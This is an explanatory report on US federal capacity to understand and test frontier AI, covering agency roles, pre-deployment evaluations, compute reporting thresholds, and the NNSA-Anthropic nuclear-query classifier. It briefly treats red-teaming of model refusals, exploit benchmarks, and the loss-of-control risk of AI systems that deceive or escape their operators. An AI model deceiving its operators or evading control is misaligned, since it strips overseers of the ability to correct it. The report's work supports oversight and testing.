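# How the US Government Builds Its Own Expertise on Frontier AI and Tests the Models Independently

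## What it means for a government to understand frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of December 2026, and governments know little about them beyond what those companies disclose. This matters because some of the models' abilities bear on national security. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help an intruder as much as an engineer trying to fix them. US federal agencies have therefore recruited people who understand the technology, tried to work out where it is heading, and tested models directly, sometimes before release.

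### Who holds the knowledge

During the Second World War, the people who best understood the atomic bomb worked for the US government at its laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, so the government didn't need outsiders to explain what the weapon could do. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts that history with AI, where private companies have led both the research and its use. The study puts the expected 2025 AI spending of Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft at up to $320 billion. By its figures, the United States houses about 74 percent of the world's computing power, and private owners hold almost 94 percent of that share. A government agency cannot build next year's model itself to find out what it will do, so it has to ask the companies.

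The companies lack some of the knowledge they need to evaluate their own models, though, because it is classified. If a model answers a question about the design of a nuclear weapon, the company's staff cannot tell whether the answer is right, because only people with security clearances can check it. Anthropic has therefore worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, to assess what nuclear information its models can provide. Intelligence agencies also have classified information about who is planning attacks and what those people still lack, so they can say which new AI abilities would help the attackers.

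The state also has legal powers that no company has. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide written that month by Horizon, which places specialists in federal offices. But the department's testing body works through voluntary agreements with developers, and the June 2026 framework for sharing models with the government before release is also voluntary.

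### The agencies and their names

Federal knowledge about AI does not sit in one office. Horizon's guide goes through eleven departments, agencies and groups of offices, and these matter most for what follows:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency, belongs to the Commerce Department and houses its AI testing body.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects classified networks.
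- The NNSA oversees three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, with classified facilities and weapons scientists.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks.
- The Treasury, which looks after the security of the financial sector, took on a large role in AI policy in 2026.
- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs federal hiring policy.
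- White House offices, among them the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, coordinate the others.

An *agency lead* is the agency formally responsible for testing models for one kind of risk, or for coordinating all such tests. In 2024 the government assigned leads by type of risk. In 2025 Egan and colleagues recommended a single lead for all AI risks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), gave the NSA's director a different kind of authority, which is to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" because they have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

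The Commerce Department's AI testing body was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Here, "the Center" refers to the body under all three names. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The Center's newest name was in use by late October 2026, a month after the executive branch changed its official vocabulary. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts are unchanged, and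 that the new term keeps the old legal definition for now. That definition is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people define, which covers even a spam filter. Elsewhere, "super intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the label more aspirational than accurate. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. This report uses "AI" because the statutes still do, as do nearly all documents from before that autumn.

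### Four steps from a laboratory to a decision

*Situational awareness* here means a government's ability to detect, understand and anticipate what AI can do. (In other writing on AI, the phrase can mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.) Egan and colleagues describe it as a capacity to detect, analyse and communicate emerging risks and opportunities. It can be divided into four steps: information reaches the government, staff can interpret it, someone uses it to forecast what comes next, and a person with the power to act receives the result in time.

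A hypothetical case shows why all four are necessary. In March, a company called Halden finds that its unreleased model can write working attacks on the software that runs water-treatment pumps. Halden plans to release the model in June, so the government needs the utilities to repair the software before then.

If Halden keeps its results private, officials will learn about the ability when everybody else does. A milder version of this has happened at a real company, Google. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, it published a short summary three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after launch. Egan and colleagues expect competition to make such delays more common.

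Or suppose Halden promptly sends results showing that the model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts. An attacker can try many times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The official who reads the results thinks 5 percent is low. Recognizing the risk requires no secret information, but it does require knowing how attackers would use the model. This is the argument for *in-house expertise*, meaning technical staff whom the government employs or borrows, as distinct from advice that companies sell or offer it.

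Suppose instead that a government analyst does the sum. She accurately describes what the model can do in March, and her superiors conclude that Halden should add safeguards. Nobody asks when an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, will be able to do the same. If one can by Christmas, Halden's safeguards provide a few months of protection, and the pumps need repair whatever Halden does.

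Even specialists find this kind of projection hard. In 2022 a group of experts and forecasters put the chance of an AI system officially earning a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 percent, and a Google system reached that standard in July 2025. Most virologists in one survey expected no model to surpass a top virology team before 2030, but by 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and matched the best of them. These cases show that a government can consult the right experts and still plan for the wrong year. They do not measure how accurate forecasters are in general, because Egan and colleagues chose them to show how fast AI moves.

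Finally, a correct projection may not reach the officials who need it in time. The memo may be classified and the officials who deal with water utilities may lack clearance, or it may arrive too late, in July. Even working out which officials need it takes some effort. Horizon points out in its June 2026 guide that the Treasury had very limited involvement in AI policy six months earlier, but that the Treasury secretary had since become one of the most active voices on the subject.

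The pumps go unrepaired in all four versions, and in three of them somebody in government held part of the answer. If each of the four steps works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴).

### How an evaluation runs

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. When testers run it before the developer releases the model, it is called *pre-deployment testing*. Either way, it gives the government information beyond the company's public statements, and a reason to employ people who can interpret the results.

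Testing begins with an access agreement between the government and the developer. It sets which version of the model the testers get and for how long, whether its safeguards are on or off, how much of its inner workings they may see, and what they may say afterwards. A few days with an unfinished version can produce very different results from a month with the final one. Testers don't need an agreement for open-weight models, which they can download without permission.

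The testers then choose a specific threat, because "cyber risk" is too broad to test. They can test, for example, whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In July 2026 the Center and UK AISI examined this ability in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which the model receives a software flaw and must develop an attack that exploits it, from start to finish. Because the model is given the flaw, a high score is not evidence that it could have found the flaw itself.

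Test tasks are easier to write in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, testers can check directly whether an exploit works. They can't run a real biological weapons task, so they use written questions about laboratory problems or measure *uplift*, which is how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. In the simplest design, one group of volunteers gets the model, a similar group does not, and the testers compare the two groups' progress. Government guidance on the method was still unfinished at the end of 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced on 24 November that a draft from the Center was open for public comment.

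*Elicitation* is the effort testers make, with prompts, tools and computing time, to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task when given one short prompt may succeed with a code editor, a search tool and a hundred attempts. One success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure proves only that these testers, with this much effort, did not bring it out. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. *Red-teaming*, in which experts act as attackers or misusers to find weaknesses, tests whether the refusal holds up.

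Scoring then turns the attempts into a success rate with a margin of error. NIST's chart for Kimi K3, for example, shows success rates with 95 percent confidence intervals. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, its interval runs from about 21 to 39 percent, so a rival that solves 36 may be no better. Small test sets are common where each task takes an expert weeks to write, and a ranking based on a small set can easily be due to chance.

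A score also needs a baseline, and the same model can look harmless or alarming depending on which one is used. The Kimi K3 assessment compared the model with other models, which is the right comparison for judging whether it adds anything to what attackers could already use. The virology test compared models with human experts. GPT-4 Turbo outperformed 43 percent of them in 2023, and o3 outperformed 94 percent two years later. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't, and the result depends heavily on whether the second group may search the web.

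Last, the testers write a report. The developer may get a version early enough to fix problems, officials may get a classified version, and the public may get a summary or nothing. Even if the testing was flawless, the evaluation has failed if the report reaches a decision-maker only after the model's release.

### Five meanings of "independent"

*Independent testing* is testing in which the developer does not control the methods, staff or conclusions. A government's testers may also need protection from the politicians above them. Asking who controls access, methods, staff, money and publication can help show how independent the testing is.

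Under a voluntary agreement, the developer controls access. It can offer a model late, offer a weaker version, or decline, so a tester who expects to need access again next year has a motive to stay on good terms with the developer. An open-weight model removes this pressure.

A government can have full access to a model and still rely on a company to decide what to test for. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the Center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark's purpose as helping government agencies determine the risk of models in chemistry. Borrowing a test is quick and inexpensive, and the agency can still run it without the developer of the model under test, but it has to trust Scale's judgement about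 which chemistry is dangerous.

Both staffing and funding can compromise a government testing body's independence. Most people with the right skills work for developers, used to, or could earn far more by doing so. A tester on loan from a company, or hoping to join one, has a reason to go easy on it, and a tester whom a new administration can dismiss has a reason to avoid awkward findings. The body itself depends on developers if it relies on their fees or free computing, and on Congress if it relies on appropriations.

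A developer can negotiate the right to remove passages from a test report, and a government can classify the whole report. The cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is secret, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model to pass it but also prevents outsiders from checking whether it measures what it should. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting the high-stakes outputs of AI on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, and the same concern applies to a secret verdict on a model. In a nuclear or biological test, however, an exact account of what the model got right would itself be dangerous, so testers can at most publish the scores and withhold the tasks.

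## 2021 to 2024: proposals for monitoring, a reporting rule and a hiring drive

### A proposal to measure AI from the outside

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI as regularly as they measure inflation and traffic. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. Officials at the time mostly learned about AI by calling experts together, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too ad hoc and too slow. They thought governments could do much better with public information alone. The AI technologies affecting society in 2021 had spent well over a decade in research and development, so an office that followed the research could have begun preparing long before those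 technologies spread.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating the same measurement to detect changes. An official learns very little from a single count of research papers on AI for cyberattacks. By repeating the count every few months, and doing the same for papers on cyberdefense, the official can see when work on attack is outpacing work on defense and move research money in response.

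Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure two things. The first was the behavior of AI products already on sale. NIST had provided a model for this in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to run continually, because companies keep updating their products and earlier results may not hold for the new versions.

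The other was the progress of research, which officials would follow by counting papers, tracking scores on standard tests, and measuring the data, money and computing power that went into new systems. These inputs could give earlier warning than test scores. For language models, the paper cited research linking the computing power used in development to a system's potential for benefit and harm. A government that knew where companies were using large amounts of computing power would have an early idea of who was about to build a powerful system. Two years later, this idea became the basis of a federal reporting duty.

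Whittlestone and Clark wanted the government to set the objectives and keep the core datasets and search tools, though universities and companies could do some of the work. They argued that officials who do the measuring learn to interpret the technology, can reuse their tools when the questions change, and depend less on outsiders. A government could use the results to check whether products complied with regulations, publish rankings like the Energy Star labels for efficient appliances, choose which research to fund, and get early warning of risks.

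The paper also warned that the plan could fail if a government created a measurement body with no real connection to policymakers. The body would then produce findings that policymakers didn't need for any decision. The paper recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for a particular group of officials with a particular problem. It suggested, for example, a competition to find weaknesses in widely used computer vision systems.

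Under the plan, governments would analyze what was commercially available and would not seek more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get. This restriction, which appears in a footnote, now looks like the plan's main limitation, although the plan elsewhere allows that some security monitoring might involve companies sharing confidential information about threats. Under the footnote's terms, an office could not test a model before it went on sale. In the water-pump example above, it would have learned about the danger in June, at the same time as the attackers.

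Later proposals went much further. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for developers to report their systems' capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles to governments, and for legal protection for whistleblowing employees. It warns that without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. By then, the United States had tried and abandoned a compulsory reporting system.

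### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, was useful in many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against such uses.

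These companies had to tell the government about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

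Of everything companies had to report, the test results went furthest beyond what a customer could see. NIST was to write guidance on how to red-team a model. Until it did, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The government would see private results, but the company still chose and ran the tests. A developer that had tested carefully for dangerous abilities would have more worrying results to report than one that had barely tested.

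The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The law does not obviously cover general-purpose chatbots. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, the Commerce Department argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI and would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. The department said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models and whether the models were reliable and safe from tampering. The government also had to know what an enemy could do with the models, in case the defense industry needed investment to counter it.

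The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, noted that the order's concerns reached far beyond defense, to algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, while the power to demand reports came from a Cold War law about defending the nation. This is a fair point about the order as a whole, but it applies less to the reporting duty, where most of the listed dangers were ones a defense ministry would recognize. The duty was also modest, since a company had to report but did not need permission to train or release a model.

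### Counting to 10²⁶

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training. The government wanted companies to report their plans, so the order used a quantity they could calculate in advance, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

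A common rule of thumb gives the number for a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

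Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens of text (1.5 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a third of the threshold, so the developer does not have to report it. With a trillion parameters (10¹²) and 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³), the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold, so the developer must report it.

The result depends on how a developer counts operations. Computer chips usually do the multiplication and the addition in one step, and a developer that counted this step as a single operation would halve its total. The trillion-parameter model would then come to 6 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The department's proposed rule addressed this by counting the combined step as two operations. The result also depends on the model's design, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for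 any one token, and only those belong in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, its training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

The order set the reporting threshold for computing clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or under 12 days. Real training runs operate well below the maximum speed. At 40 percent of it, the same work would take 29 days.

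### The proposed rule of 2024 and its end

The Commerce Department first collected the information through a compulsory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, published a proposal in the Federal Register for a permanent system.

Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was doing a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have seven more days to respond if the bureau needed clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

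The six-month horizon meant that officials would often hear of a model before training began, which outside monitoring could not guarantee. But a company that made its plans on 16 April, the day after one deadline, would not have to report them until 15 July, and its answers to the bureau's questions might not arrive until mid-August. A fast developer could have finished training by then.

The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. The order had covered only machines in a single data center. The bureau dropped that condition and raised the minimum connection speed between machines. A company would no longer be able to avoid reporting merely by spreading its chips over several sites.

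Few companies would have had to do any of this. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the new respondents to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. The bureau also said the training threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was meant for the next generation of models, and the bureau expected to revise the threshold as technology advanced.

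Only officials would have seen the answers, because the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing what it collects in this way unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. That made it easier for companies to be candid, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell what officials learned from the January survey or whether anyone acted on it.

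The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when the administration changed. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through an order on "harmful" executive actions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The proposed rule then had no order to carry out. The revocation removed the instruction to use the Defense Production Act but left the Act unchanged.

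Training-compute thresholds spread to other rules. In its last days, the Biden administration used one to decide which model weights needed an export license, a restriction that Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the first of its kind. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

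### How well the threshold would have worked

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures that bear directly on this choice of threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. The count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

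So a threshold that was above nearly every model in use in 2024 would have missed some of the leading models of 2026, because training methods improved. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms and not simply from more computing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Kaplan and McCandlish are listed first on the 2020 study that Whittlestone and Clark had cited for the link between computing power and what a language model can do. That link still exists, but the same amount of computing now produces a more capable model, so each year more capable models can fall below a fixed threshold.

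Officials might still have learned something about Anthropic under the rule, because "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the exceptions may be the models that matter most. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ without contradicting the statement. One such training run would have required the company to notify the bureau. The proposal does not make clear whether the bureau could then have asked about the company's smaller models. Its list of questions covers all of a company's dual-use foundation models, a category defined without any computing threshold, but its introduction suggests that the duty applied only to models above the threshold.

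Nesov's estimates show how hard it is for even a well-informed outsider to judge whether a model crosses the threshold. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4.x models used 650 billion parameters at a time and 120 tokens of text for each parameter. By the formula above, that is about 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. After Kaplan's post he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or about 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below it. An official without the power to demand the figures would be in much the same position, since developers generally keep them secret for competitive reasons.

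One remedy is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, which would cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the first example. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A lower threshold would also cover developers with much smaller budgets, and it would need lowering again as methods improved. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly. In 2024, though, the department expected its updates to limit the number of companies covered, which suggests it was considering a higher threshold.

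Kaplan's post discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers set themselves limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, so it avoids the main weakness of the 10²⁶ threshold. However, it does not account for reinforcement learning, and a company cannot know it for certain until it has trained the model. A government would also have to rely on the company to measure it.

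A training threshold is therefore most useful for deciding whom to ask and when. It is a poor guide to what a model can do, and McCandlish himself wanted regulators to consider models' actual abilities as well. Executive Order 14409 took this approach with its test of cyber capability. The government needs people who can design and run such tests.

### The hiring drive

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led, had already warned of this shortage. Its final report, in March 2021, called the lack of skilled people the government's most conspicuous weakness in AI and the greatest obstacle to buying, building and using the technology for national security. The Commission proposed a national academy whose graduates would have to work for the government for several years, and a reserve corps of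 civilian technologists who would serve part-time. Neither existed when Biden signed his order two and a half years later.

Whittlestone and Clark expected the work of measuring AI to produce skilled officials, but the Commission wanted to recruit such officials first, mainly so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies could use AI. Installing a translation system for an embassy takes different skills from finding out whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen.

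Executive Order 14110 committed the government to attracting and keeping AI professionals who would help it both "harness and govern" the technology, and to making it easier for them to join. The professions it mentioned included technology, management, procurement, ethics and law. The resulting campaign, which the administration called the AI talent surge, relied largely on faster hiring procedures and on existing fellowships that bring technologists into agencies for limited terms.

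The White House said agencies had hired more than 150 people for AI and "AI-enabling" jobs by late April 2024, and more than 200 by late July. That was roughly one recruit for every ten thousand employees in a civilian workforce of over two million. Some came through the Presidential Innovation Fellows program. Others joined the Department of Homeland Security, which planned an "AI Corps" of 50. Early recruits worked on speeding up permits, advised on the government's AI investments, and wrote policy for agencies' own use of AI.

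These totals included no separate figure for specialists in frontier models, and the kinds of work involved suggest there were few. Most recruits were hired to help agencies use AI well, as the Commission had urged. That work helps somewhat with situational awareness, because an agency that uses AI every day is harder to mislead about it. But very little of it involved examining models the leading companies were about to release. That job fell mainly to the Center, which the Commerce Department set up after the order. The government lost part of what it had gained from the surge through departures in 2025.

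## 2024: agencies assigned by type of risk, and the first tests of unreleased models

### The Center and its first agreements

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the Center in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, which cannot require a company to hand over a product, so the Center had to ask for the models it wanted to test.

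The Center announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. The agreements gave the Center access to each company's major new models before and after release. They were not legally binding, as Jackson explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so either company could have stopped cooperating without penalty.

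The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed two weeks later would have covered more developers, but it relied on the developers' own tests. Under the agreements, government staff tested the models, but only those from the two companies that had volunteered. The proposal lapsed, so the government depended on companies to volunteer.

### Who was to test what

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies on 24 October 2024. It gave each agency a deadline in days for each task, which the table converts to a date. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces the text.

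| Type of testing | Who was responsible | Tasks and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests for all risks except nuclear | The Center | Test at least two frontier models before release (22 April 2025) |
| Classified tests for cyberattack | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Be able to run rapid, systematic tests (21 February 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological tests, classified and unclassified | Energy Department, mainly the NNSA | Be able to run rapid, systematic tests (21 February 2025); complete initial evaluations of a model (22 April 2025); report to the president (21 July 2025) |
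| Classified tests for chemical and biological weapons | Energy Department, Department of Homeland Security and the Center together | Agree on a roadmap (22 May 2025); open a pilot testing project at the Energy Department (21 July 2025) |

The Center was also the government's main point of contact with developers. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the Center would tell the developer and pass on recommendations, which the developer could ignore. The Center had until April 2025 to issue guidance on testing and managing risks, and to choose or develop benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and coding. Each year it had to report to the president on what the tests had found, whether developers' fixes had worked, and whether the test methods were good enough.

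Some of these duties were firmer than others. Biden directed that the NSA "shall develop" its capability but that the Energy Department "shall seek to develop" one, and he made the Center's tests "subject to private sector cooperation". Three agencies shared the classified chemical and biological testing, with none in charge, and they had to start by making a plan. It had to include ways to keep the tests from being mistaken for weapons development, a real concern when a government has biologists work with a powerful model in secret.

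On 20 November 2024, the Center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate the agencies' work. The Center chaired it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together, share equipment and expertise, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

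### Why divide the work by risk

The main reason is that the people with the classified knowledge to write and mark the tests already work for the NNSA and the NSA. Taking a model to them is much quicker than training new specialists at NIST. The transfer isn't simple, though, and NSM-25 had the Energy Department prepare legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models into its facilities quickly and securely.

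The arrangement also duplicates work. The Center and the NSA would both test a model for hacking ability, the Center with public material and the NSA with classified material, and the developer might have to arrange access twice. The memorandum required agencies to send the Center their results within 30 days, but only as far as the rules on classified information allowed. A Center employee without the right clearance might learn only that the NSA had tested a model.

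Loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes or resists the people responsible for it, doesn't fit well into this division of risks among agencies. The NNSA specializes in nuclear weapons and the NSA in hacking, but no agency has spent decades studying machines that deceive their operators. Biden gave the subject to the Center under the heading "system autonomy", along with tests of whether models could carry out malicious actions on their own, but the Center had no specialist agency to turn to for help with it.

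Some dangers also involve more than one type of risk. Suppose a model can break into the system a DNA-synthesis company uses to screen its orders, and can also design a sequence that the system should stop. Cyber testers would examine the break-in and biologists the sequence, and each group might reasonably rate its own result as moderate. TRAINS could have put the two results together. But the Center and the Energy Department were due to send the president separate yearly reports, and NSM-25 did not require anyone to combine them.

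### The NNSA and Anthropic

The best-documented work by a specialist agency began in April 2024, six months before the memorandum. Anthropic supplied Claude 3 Sonnet, and NNSA staff red-teamed it to see whether it would reveal information useful for building nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to continue until February 2025 with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

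After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a safeguard, which Anthropic described in 2025. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

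The NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts instead of their best material. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

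In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. About 73 percent of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, because the ones it missed made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). In practice, nearly all users who ask about nuclear matters have innocent reasons, so the false alarm rate matters much more than it did in the test.

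The test could not measure that rate precisely. If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 percent of harmless conversations would have a 5 percent chance of getting all 81 right. At a 3.6 percent rate, 10,000 harmless conversations would produce 360 false alarms. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations in which people asked about nuclear weapons because of events in the Middle East. Anthropic cleared them with another tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

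The project needed both parties because Anthropic could not have written the NNSA's list and the NNSA could not monitor Claude's users. It was less useful as a source of public knowledge. The accuracy figures measure the classifier's performance, not how much Claude itself knew about weapons. They also come from Anthropic, although the NNSA checked the labels behind them. Anthropic offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but using it was voluntary.

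### Two joint tests with Britain

In late 2024, the Center and UK AISI worked together to test two models: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period with a pre-release version, and they gave the developer their findings before launch.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how staff first ran practice tasks and read the results to find faults in their own set-up that might be lowering the model's performance. They fixed the faults, then ran the full set of tasks. In many tests the model worked as an agent. It received a task and a list of software tools, proposed a command, received the result of running it on a virtual computer, and continued until it finished or ran out of steps.

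For comparison, the testers ran the same tasks on models that were already public: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For the o1 test, they added the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
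|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| The Center: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

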